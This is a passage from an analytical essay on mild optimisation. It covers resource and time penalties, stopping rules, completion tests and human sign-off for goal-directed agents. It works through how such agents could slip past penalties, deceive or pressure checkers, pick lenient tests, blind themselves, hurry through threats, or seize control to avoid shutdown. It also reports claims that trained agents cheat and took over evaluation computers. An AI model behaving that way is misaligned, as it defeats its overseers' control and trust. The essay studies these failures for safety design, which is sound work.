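Here $U$ is the utility of the result, $R$ is the amount of the resource the agent uses, and $\lambda$, the penalty weight, is the utility it loses per unit used. The penalty applies from the start, at the same rate for planning the job, doing it and checking it. The agent still maximises expected utility, but it now gains something from every unit it leaves unused. This draws it away from checking, as the second task did for the earlier agent, except that the penalty never runs out.

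The idea resembles regularisation in machine learning. Engineers who train a neural network often add a penalty for large weights (the numbers the network learns), because a network that relies on precise combinations of large weights tends to memorise its training examples. In 2019 the AI researcher Beren Millidge, prompted by reading Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, suggested adding similar penalties to the utility function of a very capable agent. The comparison is imperfect because a training program can calculate the size of the weights exactly, whereas someone has to measure an agent's use of energy or time in the world.

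### Letting the agent set its own deadline

The AI safety researcher Linda Linsefors worked out a version of the design in 2019, with time as the resource. She starts from a bounded utility function $U(T)$ that depends only on the state of the world at a single moment $T$. It might be 1 if a certain widget exists at that moment and 0 if it does not. The agent then maximises

$$U(T) - \lambda T$$

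where $T$ counts from the start of the optimisation and the agent chooses $T$ as part of its plan.

To find the longest time it could choose, compare a plan that ends at $T$ with stopping at once. The plan can score at most $U_{max} - \lambda T$. Stopping at once scores at least $U_{min}$, since no time has passed. The plan is therefore worth choosing only if

$$U_{max} - \lambda T \geq U_{min}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad T \leq T_{max} = \frac{U_{max} - U_{min}}{\lambda}$$

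In the widget example, with a charge of 0.01 per day, the limit is 100 days. The limit tightens as the agent makes progress. If it is already 99% sure that the widget exists, it can gain at most 0.01 by continuing, so it will never plan to spend more than one further day.

Linsefors writes that the AI will never keep going beyond $T_{max}$, which is true if the agent commits itself to a value of $T$ at the outset. An agent that can revise its plan can go past $T_{max}$, because it ignores the charges it has already incurred when it decides whether to continue. Suppose each attempt to build the widget takes 50 days and has a 60% chance of success. The charge for an attempt is 0.5 and its expected value is 0.6, so the agent tries. If the attempt fails, the same calculation applies and the agent tries again. There is a 16% chance that the first two attempts both fail, and the third takes the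 agent past day 100. On average it needs about 83 days. For an agent that can revise its plan, $T_{max}$ limits only the average time, so a designer who wants a firm limit has to add a separate deadline.

Linsefors decided against a deadline alone because designers don't know in advance when further work will stop being useful. An agent with a month to do a day's work can spend the other 29 days checking it. If the agent chooses $T$, it can finish as soon as another day of work is worth less than the charge, which is a form of mild optimisation.

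She argues more broadly that people must specify a powerful optimiser's goal exactly right if it has no such restraint, but only almost right if it has one. Penalising the agent's impact could also restrain it, but she thinks impact is almost impossible to define without reference to human values, because the world can change in too many ways. Time is a single quantity, and measuring it requires no judgement about values.

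She prefers physical time to clock ticks or a count of computing operations. She calls this an intuition, but gives two reasons. A charge on physical time covers both thinking and acting, which should leave fewer loopholes. It also applies when the agent delegates work, because time passes while the helper works. A helper that keeps working after $T$ is a separate problem.

### The price of a check

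Take again the agent that is 99% sure it has finished, and for which each check halves the remaining doubt. The $n$th check adds $0.01/2^n$ to expected utility. If a check uses one unit and $\lambda$ is $10^{-5}$, the agent makes the check only when

$$\frac{0.01}{2^n} > 10^{-5}$$

The ninth check adds about 0.0000195 and the tenth about 0.0000098, so the agent stops after nine. The remaining doubt is about one in 51,000. For a goal worth between 0 and 1, Linsefors's formula gives a limit of 100,000 units, and the nine checks use very little of it.

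Assuming the same penalty for every check understates the penalty for later checks, which usually need new kinds of evidence. If the $n$th check uses $2^n$ units, the penalty doubles with each check while the benefit halves. The agent then stops after four checks, which use 30 units in total, and accepts a remaining doubt of one in 1,600.

If the goal becomes a million times as valuable and the charge stays the same, an agent that uses one unit per check makes 29 checks, and its spending limit rises to 100 billion units. If each check uses twice as many units as the one before, the agent makes 14 checks, which use 32,766 units in total. The agent's behaviour depends only on the ratio between the value of the goal and the charge, so a penalty weight that suits a batch of paperclips may hardly restrain an agent with a far more valuable task. Giving the agent a list of tasks and adding up the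 scores also raises the limit in proportion to the length of the list.

The next table varies the penalty weight instead. It assumes the job uses 200 units, has a 99% chance of success and is worth 1, and that each later check uses one unit.

| $\lambda$ per unit | Does the agent do the job? | Checks afterwards | Spending limit in units |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{-2}$ | No | None | 100 |
| $10^{-3}$ | Yes | 3 | 1,000 |
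| $10^{-5}$ | Yes | 9 | 100,000 |
| $10^{-8}$ | Yes | 19 | 100 million |
| $10^{-11}$ | Yes | 29 | 100 billion |

In the first row, the penalty for doing the job is 2 units of utility and the gain is at most 1, so the agent does nothing. A commenter on Linsefors's proposal said that with a large enough $\lambda$ the AI is "safe and useless". Millidge counts this in favour of such penalties, because an agent that is penalised too heavily fails safely. That is reasonable if the agent foresees the penalty. But an agent that discovers halfway through that the work will take much longer than it expected may abandon the job, which could be dangerous if the job is to restart a chemical plant.

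At the other end of the table, the number of checks rises slowly, and dividing $\lambda$ by a thousand adds only ten. This depends on each check halving the remaining doubt. If each check removed only a thousandth of it, an agent with a penalty weight of $10^{-8}$ would make about 6,900 checks instead of 19. The spending limit holds however well the checks work, but at that weight it is 100 million units, or more than 11,000 years if the unit is an hour.

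Another commenter asked how anyone would set the penalty weight $\lambda$ safely, and the proposal gives no method. For an ordinary job, choosing $\lambda$ is easier than setting a deadline, because the designer only has to judge how much time the result is worth, not how long the work should take. An owner usually knows what an hour of computing costs. That price includes the owner's electricity bill but not any harm the agent does to other people while it works.

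Developers also have a commercial reason to set the charge too low. Millidge points out that such penalties always make an agent less effective at its task, by design, and that competing developers would probably leave them out.

### Goals without a ceiling

Linsefors requires a bounded utility function because the charge does not set a limit without one. Suppose the agent scores 1 for every paperclip, and each clip uses 50 units. At $\lambda = 10^{-5}$, the charge for each clip is only 0.0005, so the next clip is always worth making, and $U_{max}$ and $T_{max}$ do not exist. Raising $\lambda$ does not lead to a moderate number of clips either, because every clip is worth making when $\lambda$ is below 0.02 per unit and none is when it is above that.

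A charge on time alone is weaker still. An agent that builds factories that build more factories might double its output every month. Output that keeps doubling eventually outgrows a charge that rises by a fixed amount each month, so however large $\lambda$ is, a long enough plan scores better than stopping. Millidge raises this problem, noting that an agent that expects a billion trillion paperclips might accept almost any charge now. He suggests making the agent discount the future heavily and giving it small goals to begin with. The discount helps only if it reduces the value of future paperclips faster than output grows, while a small goal again limits the reward the agent can earn.

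With a charge, a function that approaches a ceiling without reaching it can be enough to make the agent stop. Without the charge, $n/(n+1)$ always rewards another paperclip. With it, the agent stops at 44 clips, because the 45th would add slightly less than the 0.0005 charged for it.

The score also needs a floor, because without one a remote possibility of a large error can greatly increase the resources the agent is willing to use. The squared-error goals that Pihlakas recommends have a maximum of zero but no minimum, so Linsefors's formula gives no limit for them. We can still find a limit from the agent's expected score if it stops now, since continuing can at most raise that score to zero. The agent in the earlier example expected −4 because it was unsure of its count, so it would use up to $4/\lambda$ units. The one-in-a-million chance that a faulty machine had made 10,000 extra clips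 lowered its expected score by a further 100, which raises the limit 26-fold to $104/\lambda$.

### What the meter misses

An agent penalised for using one resource has a reason to use another instead. If it is penalised only for its own computing, it might write to a thousand customers asking them to count their paperclips. The designer can add penalties for energy, materials and other people's time, each with its own weight, but the agent will then prefer plans that use resources missing from the list.

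Millidge considers charging the agent for computation, energy and its effect on the Earth, and identifies loopholes in these charges. If the designer measures computation in floating-point operations, a standard unit of computer arithmetic, the agent might move its thinking to a physical system whose activity isn't counted. To avoid a charge on energy, it might invent a reversible computer, which in principle uses almost no energy because it never erases information. A reader of a later post on computation penalties suggested charging instead for negentropy, roughly the physical order that processes use up. This would close some loopholes, but probably not the one for reversible computers, which also use up very little order.

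Millidge replies that such tricks would take immense amounts of energy and thought, which the agent's existing utility function would already penalise. An agent that wants only a million paperclips would not rebuild the solar system to escape a penalty it could avoid with fewer resources by making the paperclips in the usual way.

The halving example shows that Millidge's reply is stronger against elaborate evasions than against easy ones. After finishing the job, the agent runs nine checks and accepts a small remaining doubt. Together, the charge for those checks and the remaining doubt reduce its score by about 0.00011, which equals the charge for eleven checks. The agent could not gain more than that by evading the charge, so it has no reason to invent a new kind of computer. But it does have a reason to use any loophole that would reduce its score by less than that amount, and running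 the checks on an unmetered office computer could easily be one.

Millidge raises a deeper objection that a superintelligent agent might discover that time, energy and distance are not basic features of reality, and the penalties would then have no clear meaning. He answers that the agent would have to translate its whole utility function, including the penalties, into its new understanding of the world, so the penalties might survive better than restrictions added from outside. It is not clear why the translation would be accurate. If the agent translated its goal correctly but its energy penalty incorrectly, it would pursue the same goal with less restraint on its energy use.

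His last proposal is to penalise the agent for interacting with matter away from Earth, with a penalty that grows linearly or exponentially with distance. He presents this as a backstop in case other safeguards fail. Even an AI that killed everyone on Earth would not spread through the universe, which he says would at least give the aliens a chance. The penalty would prevent Bostrom's self-copying space probes but would not stop an agent from seizing every computer on Earth to count its paperclips.

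### Damage done in a hurry

A charge for physical time is harder to evade than a charge for operations, but it gives the agent a reason to hurry. One commenter imagined an agent that had to obtain a widget. It could order the parts and wait a few weeks, or it could get the widget sooner by taking control of nuclear weapons and holding the world to ransom, so that everyone at the widget factory worked without rest until they died of exhaustion. If it could build the widget faster with self-replicating nanotechnology, it would have no reason to care whether the technology was toxic.

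Suppose the charge is 0.01 per day, the order takes 21 days and the ransom takes two. The total charge is then 0.21 for the order and 0.02 for the ransom, so the agent prefers the ransom unless the ransom is at least 19 percentage points less likely to succeed. Without the charge, the agent would have ranked the plans only by their chances of success and might well have chosen the order.

Linsefors says that the charge mainly serves to stop the agent from exploiting errors in its goal too aggressively, and that it does little about side effects nobody has tried to specify. She recommends giving the agent a separate reason not to destroy the world. Another commenter saw an advantage in the time pressure, since a hurried agent might find it easier to be honest with human judges than to work out how to fool them. That helps when honesty is quicker, but in the widget example the threat is quicker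 than the order.

A charge on time also ignores how much the agent does at once. The charge is the same for an hour on one computer as for an hour on a million, so the agent has a reason to acquire more machines if they would shorten the job. One commenter's suggestion would partly solve this, although it was made in response to a problem in physics. According to general relativity, observers who move differently can disagree about how much time has passed, so "physical time" has no single meaning. The simple solution is to choose one clock, but the commenter suggested charging for the size of the region of space and time in which the agent acts, or for the size of its boundary. The charge would then be larger for an hour spread over a million machines around the world than for an hour in one room, though this method would be much harder to apply.

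Millidge proposes penalising excessive speed. The designer estimates that the task should take $N$ seconds, and the agent receives a steep penalty for finishing sooner. Millidge hopes this would slow the agent to a pace that people or other machines could audit. But the estimate is the same kind of guess that Linsefors wanted to avoid. An agent ahead of schedule also has a reason to delay, and if nothing else penalises checking, it may as well spend the time checking. An agent could also still follow the ransom plan by carrying out the threat on the first day and delivering the widget on the last.

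### Searching for the best plan at full strength

A commenter asked whether Linsefors's agent still searches through all possible plans and all values of $T$ for the best combination, which hardly seems mild. The charge changes which plan ranks first but doesn't necessarily change how thoroughly the agent searches. Suppose one plan in a billion exploits a fault in the meter and scores 0.99, while the best plan that doesn't exploit it scores 0.98. An agent that compares every plan will find the one that exploits the fault and rank it first.

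Linsefors counts time from the start of the optimisation, so a longer search lowers the agent's utility. The commenter questioned whether the agent has any control over its search. If its program always compares every plan before acting, the time spent comparing lowers every plan's score equally, and the search takes as long as before. The penalty can shorten the search only if the agent can decide when to stop thinking.

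Computer scientists call this kind of decision metareasoning, and they studied it long before anyone proposed it as a safety measure. Hay, Russell and colleagues (2014), in *Selecting Computations*, trace it to two proposals from 1968, one of them by the statistician I. J. Good, who wanted to control how chess programs search. Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald gave the theory its standard form in *Principles of metareasoning* (1991). Its central quantity is the value of computation. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to select computations*, define this as the expected improvement in the agent's final decision from doing a computation and then continuing in the best way, minus the cost of all the computing involved. The agent stops computing when no available computation has a positive value.

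A simpler rule considers only the next step. If $b$ stands for the agent's present beliefs, $b'$ for its beliefs after one more computation, and $U(b)$ for the utility it can expect if it acts on beliefs $b$, the value of that step is

$$E[U(b')] - U(b) - \lambda$$

For the $n$th check in the halving example, this is $0.01/2^n - 10^{-5}$, which is positive up to the ninth check. Callaway and colleagues note that the one-step rule is optimal when each computation improves the decision by less than the one before. The halving example meets this condition, so nine checks is optimal.

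When the condition fails, the one-step rule stops too early. Their example is an emergency manager who must decide which cities to evacuate before a tornado arrives. One simulation may not be convincing enough to justify leaving a city unevacuated, while two might be. The first simulation's own benefit doesn't justify the resources it uses, so an agent following the rule runs neither. For an agent that tends to check too much, this error is in the safer direction, but it also makes the agent less careful when care matters.

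Calculating the full value of computation is impractical except in small problems. Callaway and colleagues therefore trained a program to estimate it from quantities that are easier to calculate, including the benefit of one more computation and the benefit of perfect information. In one test, the program had to predict which of two outcomes would occur. It gained 1 point for a correct prediction and lost 1 for a wrong one, and it could take up to 29 noisy clues before answering, each for a points deduction. At every deduction tested, its average score was within 5.19% of the best possible. Where taking more than one clue was worthwhile, it beat the one-step rule by 20.3% on average. An agent can evidently learn when to stop thinking in a toy problem, but in a large one it will probably only approximate the formula's stopping point.

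The theory also gives a general form of Linsefors's limit. Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations by an optimal agent is at most

$$\frac{\text{value of perfect information}}{\text{cost of one computation}}$$

In the halving example, an agent with perfect information could repair any failure, which is worth 0.01. The limit is therefore 1,000 checks, far below the 100,000 units Linsefors's formula allows but still well above nine.

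This too is a limit on the average. Hay and colleagues describe an agent choosing between an option that succeeds half the time and another that succeeds either one-third or two-thirds of the time. It simulates the second option to find out which. If successes and failures keep cancelling out, the agent stays as uncertain as it was at the start, and another simulation remains worthwhile. Longer runs are exponentially less likely, and the agent eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. In a simpler case, where the unknown success rate is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, they prove a firm limit of $1/(4c) - 3$ simulations, where $c$ is the cost of each, so the limit is 24,997 when $c = 10^{-5}$.

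*Mechanism-Based Intelligence* (Grassi, 2026) applies the same stopping rule to groups of agents. Each agent subtracts a penalty for its own planning and stops when further planning would gain no more than the penalty it adds. Grassi warns that agents without suitable incentives may save computation in ways that harm the whole system, which is another reason not to treat using less computation as proof of a better agent.

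### Utilities that depend on the agent's own thinking

Megan Kinniment's *Exploring Mild Behaviour in Embedded Agents* applies metareasoning to the worry about full-strength search. An embedded agent is part of the world it acts on. It thinks on a physical chip, so its utility function can refer to its thinking as it can to anything else. Kinniment argues that if thinking lowers the agent's utility, the agent will direct some of its optimising power at its own optimisation.

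She illustrates this with a machine that prints tickets. Each ticket carries a random number between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely. The player pays $c$ for each one and can stop at any time and cash in the highest. If the best ticket so far is worth $x$, another ticket has a probability of $1-x$ of beating it, by $(1-x)/2$ on average. Buying it is worthwhile only if

$$\frac{(1-x)^2}{2} > c, \qquad \text{or} \qquad x < 1 - \sqrt{2c}$$

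At a price of 0.02, the player should accept the first ticket above 0.8, which takes about five tickets on average. At a price of $10^{-5}$, the threshold rises to about 0.9955 and the average to about 224 tickets. If the price is above 0.5, the player should not buy any tickets. An agent that searches through plans in the same way takes the first plan that is good enough, even though it is maximising expected utility throughout.

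This agent behaves like a satisficer but lacks the ordinary satisficer's incentive to turn itself into a maximiser. Its threshold follows from its utility function, and removing the threshold would lower its total score. Kinniment suggests the design might therefore be reflectively stable by default, at least in this simple model.

She also thinks that mild search could help protect an imperfect charge. Suppose the agent could avoid the charge by moving its computing elsewhere. Plans that do this would score very well, and a full search would find them. But until the agent first moves its computing, it is still charged for thinking, so it takes the first acceptable plan it finds. If most acceptable plans don't avoid the charge, it will probably take one of those.

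The charge works only until the agent finds the loophole. Then thinking is no longer penalised, and the agent returns to searching at full strength. Even a partial escape reduces the penalty on thinking, which makes the next escape more likely, so Kinniment warns that behaviour could change suddenly. If the chance of escape is one in a thousand at each step, it is about 5% over 50 steps, 63% over 1,000 and more than 99% over 5,000. The method is therefore more promising for short tasks than for agents that run indefinitely. A reader of her post pointed out that the agent could also escape the charge by building a successor without it.

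Some neural networks already learn how long to compute under a penalty for computing time, and related penalties discourage language models from writing long answers. But in an agent that plans and acts, it is hard to measure the computation used to choose a plan separately from the computation used to carry it out. A general penalty applies to both, so it favours plans that are simple to execute as well as searches that end early. If a designer raises the penalty to make the agent search less intensively, the agent may also switch to a cruder way of doing the job.

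Kinniment gives the example of an agent that solves a series of increasingly difficult puzzles and can go back to check its answers. After enough checking, the charge for further computation exceeds the benefit, and the agent does best to use as little computation as possible from then on, perhaps by turning itself off. If the puzzles are too hard or the charge is too high, it may give up as soon as it realises this.

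## Specifying when the task is complete

With a resource penalty, the agent works out how much doubt to accept about whether the task is done. A designer who wants to set this in advance needs a completion test, which is a rule for when the task counts as done. Designers also need this test if completion should trigger something, such as a shutdown or the start of a penalty.

Arbital's *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an agent can satisfy as fully as possible by working on a bounded part of space, for a limited time and with limited effort. Making as many paperclips as possible does not meet this definition. Mickey's instruction to the broom to fill one cauldron sets no point at which the effort ends, even though filling a cauldron seems like a task in this sense.

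The designer can count the task as complete when a specified fact is true, when the agent is confident enough that it has succeeded, when a deadline passes, when the agent meets its quota for the period, or when someone approves the work. An agent that maximises its score will influence this test whenever that raises its score more than doing the work would, so the options differ mainly in what the agent can gain by influencing them.

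| Completion test | What the agent can gain by influencing it | When unpenalised checking stops |
|---|---|---|
| A fact about the world | Nothing by faking it, but sometimes a better chance of success by delaying it | Never, if repairs remain possible |
| 95% confidence | An easier pass, through its choice of evidence | At 95% |
| A deadline | Extra time, if a clock it can reach decides | When it is too late for repairs |
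| A quota for each period | More periods in which to score | When it endangers later periods |
| Sign-off by a checker | A pass for poor work | At sign-off |

### A fact, or the agent's confidence in it

Suppose an agent scores 1 if ten paperclips exist and 0 if they don't. It gains nothing by faking completion, for example by holding a photograph of ten paperclips in front of its own camera. It compares plans before it acts, and it can predict that the photograph would produce no paperclips and so score 0. But it never becomes certain that it has finished, so it keeps checking.

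An agent that is penalised only after achieving its goal may gain by delaying completion. In the discussion of *Superintelligence 12*, a reader proposed telling the AI to make ten paperclips and then do nothing, without killing people or disturbing the world. The reply was that making the clips already disturbs the world by a few grams of metal, so the ban on disturbance would presumably start only afterwards. The agent could do its damage before then. Since nothing penalises preparation, it might take over the planet and spend a very long time checking the design of an armoured factory, then make its ten clips when usable energy began to run out and shut down. However, an agent too weak to expect a takeover to succeed would do better to make the clips at once.

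A belief threshold counts the task as complete when the agent's own probability of success reaches a set level, such as 95%. The agent can observe when this happens. The agent in the halving example is already 99% sure, so it would stop without any extra checks.

But the score now depends on the agent's beliefs, which it can influence by choosing its evidence, even if it reasons honestly about everything it sees. Suppose it is 90% sure that a batch is sound and can run only one of two tests. A strict test catches every faulty batch. A lenient test passes every sound batch and also 47% of the faulty ones. After a pass on the lenient test, the agent's confidence is

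$$\frac{0.9}{0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.47} \approx 0.9504$$

which is just enough. The chance of a pass is 94.7% on the lenient test and 90% on the strict one, so the agent chooses the lenient test. Over 10,000 such batches, the lenient test would let through 470 faulty ones and the strict test none.

The agent can't do better than this without deceiving itself by tampering with its memory or reasoning. Evidence gathered honestly leaves confidence unchanged on average, so an agent with confidence $p$ can reach a higher threshold $c$ with a probability of at most $p/c$, which here is 94.7%.

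A designer might require the agent's confidence never to fall below the threshold again, so that it notices when a finished job goes wrong, but this rule gives the agent a reason not to check. Suppose the agent is 96% sure it has succeeded and could run a perfect inspection. The inspection has a 4% chance of revealing a failure, which would reduce the agent's confidence to zero. If the agent never looks, its confidence stays at 96%. The same incentive would lead it to blind itself or switch itself off, the problem raised in the discussion of *Satisficers want to become maximisers*. One participant there had tried to design an agent that would keep satisficing in the future, but couldn't get it to work.

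Switching off is harmless if the paperclips are in a box, and the owner may even have wanted it, but it is dangerous if the agent is running a boiler. A blinded agent could be worse, because it may still be acting. An agent could also avoid bad news in milder ways, such as leaving customers' complaints unopened.

The designer can remove this incentive by applying the threshold only once, so that the task ends for good when the agent's confidence first reaches 95%, but the agent can still choose the lenient test. Alternatively, the designer can score the agent on the actual state of the clips and use the threshold only to halt it. The agent then gains nothing from a lenient test, because faulty clips score 0, but it now has an incentive to be as sure as possible when it halts. At 94%, it could skip a modest check that would take it to 96% and instead prepare one enormous programme of tests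 and repairs that would take it to 99.99% in a single step.

### Milk as soon as possible, and milk within ten minutes

A time limit can end the task regardless of how sure the agent is that it has finished. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow gives an example that seems to need no explicit limit. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. It would be irrational for Sia to enhance her own mind, develop advanced technology or hoard resources, because doing so would delay the milk.

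Gallow uses the milk example to make a modest point. He proves that whenever two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible desires favour each one. He accepts that this does not refute Bostrom, whose claim is about what agents are likely to do. When he then treats Sia's desires as randomly drawn, he finds no general bias towards acquiring resources, but he does find one towards choices that leave less to chance. He wrote an earlier draft, *Instrumental Convergence?*, as part of a Center for AI Safety fellowship.

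According to a recent reply to the milk example, Sia would certainly fetch the milk first, but she might then convert the Earth into computing material to confirm that she had fetched it. Gallow gives the example while discussing one-off decisions, whereas the reply concerns a second decision that Sia faces after going to the store.

If $t$ is the number of minutes until the milk arrives, her utility is

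$$U = -t$$

Suppose Sia has delivered the milk but thinks there is a 1% chance that she left it at the wrong house. If she did, the minutes are still adding up, so finding and correcting the mistake an hour sooner would save 60 minutes in 1% of cases, which adds 0.6 to her expected utility. The time penalty therefore gives her a reason to check on a large scale, for example by building a thousand search robots. Before delivery, it discouraged this because building the robots would have kept the customer waiting. Now building them delays nothing if the milk has arrived, and shortens the wait if it hasn't.

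Now suppose she scores 1 if the milk is at the right door ten minutes from now and 0 if it isn't. The round trip takes four minutes, and she makes the delivery at minute four. Until minute six, she has a reason to check the delivery because she could still go back for another quart. After that, a second trip would take too long, so checking is useful only if she could fix a mistake more quickly, for example by moving the bottle to the house next door. After minute ten, nothing she does can change her score, so she has no reason to check even if she is still unsure whether she succeeded.

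The reply concludes that an agent with a goal limited in scale will over-verify unless the goal is also limited in time. The designer can state a time frame, such as making a million paperclips *today*, or make the goal repeat in fixed periods. "As soon as possible" doesn't set a time limit.

A gradual loss of value can't replace a deadline either. Suppose the milk loses half its value every ten minutes. After three hours, a successful delivery is worth less than four millionths of its original value. But the value of everything Sia could still achieve has shrunk by the same proportion, so her options keep the same order and she still ranks an unpenalised check above stopping. A gradual loss helps if each check also carries a penalty. With a 1% doubt and a penalty of $10^{-5}$, a check that would halve the doubt is no longer worth making after about 90 minutes.

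### The limits of a deadline

*Superintelligence 12* lists short time horizons among the ways to discourage an agent from building infrastructure, because long-term investments become less valuable than direct work on the problem. An agent with ten minutes to deliver milk won't open a mine if the first ore would arrive next year. How far this protects anyone depends on how quickly the agent's investments pay off. If its machines can copy themselves every minute, one machine becomes 1,024 in ten minutes and about a billion billion in an hour, provided the materials last. In general, a window of length $T$ allows growth by a factor of

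$$2^{T/d}$$

where $d$ is the doubling time. Even an agent with a one-second horizon would use up all the world's resources in the first half-second if it could, and if doing so helped it in the second half. The designer has to choose a window too short for this and still long enough for the work, without knowing how fast a more capable agent could expand.

A deadline also lets the agent ignore harm that comes later. If Sia cares only about where the milk is at minute ten, she has no reason to put the handbrake on when she leaves the van on a hill. In *Stopping Superintelligence*, Tim Tyler describes an agent that values nothing after 2100 and so won't properly protect the post-2100 environment from its waste. He compares this to a theory of ageing in which natural selection tends to postpone the effects of harmful genes until late in life, where they accumulate.

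Tyler points out that correcting this by making the agent care about the world after its deadline would give it a reason to control that later world, for example by hiring others to carry on for it. He adds that this dilemma arises only if the agent has some idea of when it will stop. If people can switch it off whenever they like, it may have no fixed date after which it can let the damage occur. But in a task like the milk delivery, an agent that must have the milk in place whenever its owner stops it will again keep checking until it is stopped, since that could happen at any minute.

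Tyler considers switching off at a set time a reasonably tractable problem and thinks that switching off on completion has a very similar solution. The two problems differ more than this suggests, because a good clock gives the time to within a fraction of a second, while it may be unclear for years whether a job is finished.

Even a good clock leaves some doubt, though, and an agent with a deadline responds to that doubt in an odd way. Let $q$ be the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. The expected score of an action $a$ is

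$$q\,V(a) + (1-q)\,k$$

where $V(a)$ is the score it can expect if there is still time, and $k$ is the score it can expect if there isn't. No action can change $k$, so the agent ranks its actions by $V(a)$ alone. It behaves exactly as if it still had time, whether $q$ is one half or one in a trillion.

Linsefors noticed this problem in her own proposal, where the agent chooses a finishing time $T$. She expected the agent to act more and more crazily as it became less likely that $T$ was still ahead. For example, at minute eleven, Sia cares only about cases in which her clock is fast. A day later, she cares only about cases in which every clock she can see is wrong by a day, perhaps because someone is deceiving her. She would then choose plans suited to those cases, although she is almost certain that she isn't in one of them.

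Linsefors's charge for time doesn't prevent this, because it too stops counting at $T$, but a charge that continued after the deadline would. For example, if a check adds 0.005 when there is still time and always carries a charge of $10^{-5}$, the agent stops once it is more than 99.8% sure that time is up. Linsefors chose instead to reward the agent for being off at time $T$, which requires a definition of "off". She also warned against leaving a strong optimiser running with no goal, because if someone accidentally gave it a tiny incentive, it might pursue that incentive until the end of time.

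Tyler disputes a related argument by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who held that even a small doubt could stop an agent from switching itself off, because it would lose so much by doing so mistakenly. Tyler answers that the designers choose the utility of being off and can keep it equal to the expected utility of staying on. The agent would then have little objection to being off but no reason to prefer it, so the designers would still need a tie-breaker.

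### A quota for every year

Suppose the agent must make exactly ten million paperclips every year. A drastic recount could lead people to close the factory, and the agent would then miss every later quota as well. The recent reply to Gallow also lists an unforeseen geological disaster and the anger of an omnipotent Creator among the risks.

The strength of this deterrent depends on how many years are left. Let $d$ be the agent's doubt about this year's quota, $r$ the probability that a drastic recount ends production for good, and $N$ the number of years still to come, each worth 1. If the recount would halve the doubt, it is worthwhile only if roughly

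$$\frac{d}{2} > rN$$

The agent, with a one-in-a-million doubt and 100 years remaining, recounts only if the risk is below five in a billion.

The later years also give the agent a reason to take control of the factory. If there is a 1% chance each year that the owners close it, the agent can expect 99 more successful years. If taking control would reduce the yearly risk to 0.1%, it could expect 999. The attempt would then be worth making at any chance of success above about 10%, even if failure meant immediate closure. An agent with a single batch to finish today has no such reason to seize control. So a repeated goal discourages reckless checking but encourages the agent to defend itself, and both effects grow with the number of years ahead.

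The designer could avoid this by having the agent care only about the current year. The quota then becomes a series of separate deadlines, and the risk that people will close the factory in January no longer deters the agent from recounting in December. Ordering only five annual batches is a compromise. It gives the agent less to protect, but the deterrent against recounting is gone in the fifth year.

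### Keeping the cauldron full

For some tasks, the person who gives the instruction may not know what would count as finishing. If Mickey wants the cauldron full before 1 pm, he might mean that it has to be full at some moment before then, or at 1 pm itself. A broom that fills it at noon can ignore a later spill under the first reading, but must guard the cauldron for an hour under the second. If Mickey gives no time, he may want the cauldron to be full when the sorcerer returns, or to stay full until someone uses the water, or he may not have thought about it.

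The broom's incentives depend heavily on how long the cauldron must stay full. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance in any hour that the cauldron leaks or someone knocks it over. If the broom leaves it alone, the cauldron has a 99.9% chance of staying full for an hour, about an 84.5% chance for a week, and about a one in 6,400 chance for a year. If the water only has to last an hour, perfect protection adds at most 0.001 to the broom's expected utility. If it has to last a year, protection is worth nearly as much as the whole task, so the broom has good reason to build walls and keep people out of the room.

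A person can reduce this incentive by ending the job at a specific event, such as a handover. In building contracts, an architect often certifies that the building is complete, after which the builder has to repair defects only for a limited period. Similarly, an agent could fill the cauldron, be responsible for leaks until 2 pm, and then have no further responsibility for the water.

According to Arbital's *Open subproblems in aligning a Task-based AGI*, another advantage of agents built for limited tasks is that they can consult the user before and during the work when something is ambiguous. This works only if the agent recognises the ambiguity. For example, a broom that takes "fill the cauldron" to mean "keep it full for ever" won't ask how long the water has to last.

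### Asking someone to sign it off

If a person decides when the work is done, the agent doesn't have to resolve every ambiguity in advance, and it gets a clear signal to stop. If the agent scores 1 for approval and 0 otherwise, it has nothing more to gain after a "yes", unless it doubts that it heard correctly.

The price of that clarity is that the agent now gains from approval whether or not the work is good. Suppose it can do a job properly 60% of the time, and the checker catches 90% of the failures. The chance of approval is

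$$0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.1 = 0.64$$

If the agent makes its failures look more convincing, so that the checker catches only half of them, the chance rises to 0.8. The agent can therefore raise its score by a quarter without doing better work. If it can pressure the checker or forge the approval, it may have no reason to do the work. An agent whose score depended on whether the task was actually complete would gain nothing from these tactics.

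The incentive is weakest for tasks that are much easier to check than to do. A program can confirm that a completed sudoku follows the rules, and no argument from the agent will make it accept a wrong answer, although the agent may still be able to alter the program. The incentive is strongest for work that the checker can't properly judge, such as a long report on an unfamiliar subject.

It is hard to train a system without something like a sign-off, because training can reward only what someone can measure. In The Korea Times' *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026), the economist Daron Acemoglu blames recent security breaches by AI agents on training that relentlessly optimises imperfect measures, including user approval and completion rates for simple tasks. He thinks this leads models to game the measures, cheat, hide what they are doing and give wrong answers overconfidently.

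Paul Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, also argues that present training methods produce models that want high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. Penalties for cheating sometimes teach them to cheat more cleverly. In one incident he discusses, agents that OpenAI was testing took over the computers running their evaluation. Christiano considers the risk of an AI takeover exceptionally high, whereas Acemoglu sees no compelling evidence that better trained and monitored models would escape human control. Both think the pursuit of scores is already producing bad behaviour, which matters for sign-off whoever is right about takeovers.

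Designers could try to make the agent indifferent to the checker's decision by compensating it for a refusal. The agent would then have no reason to influence the checker, but it would also lose approval as a reason to do good work, so its goal would have to provide another reason.

The agent's incentives also depend on how sign-off works. If the checker can withdraw approval later, the agent has a reason to hide later evidence of failure, much as an agent with a permanent belief threshold has a reason to blind itself. Making approval final removes that reason, but the checker can then no longer correct a mistake. A busy checker may also never answer. If a week's silence counts as refusal, the agent has a reason to pester the checker, and if it counts as approval, the agent has a reason to submit its weakest work while the checker is away.

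## A penalty that begins once the task is done

With a completion test in place, a designer can let resources start to count only when the task is finished. The agent then maximises

$$U - \lambda R_{after}$$

where $U$ is the utility of the finished task and $R_{after}$ is the amount of resources the agent uses after finishing it. The agent can use whatever the job needs, but every later unit of steel or electricity lowers its score.

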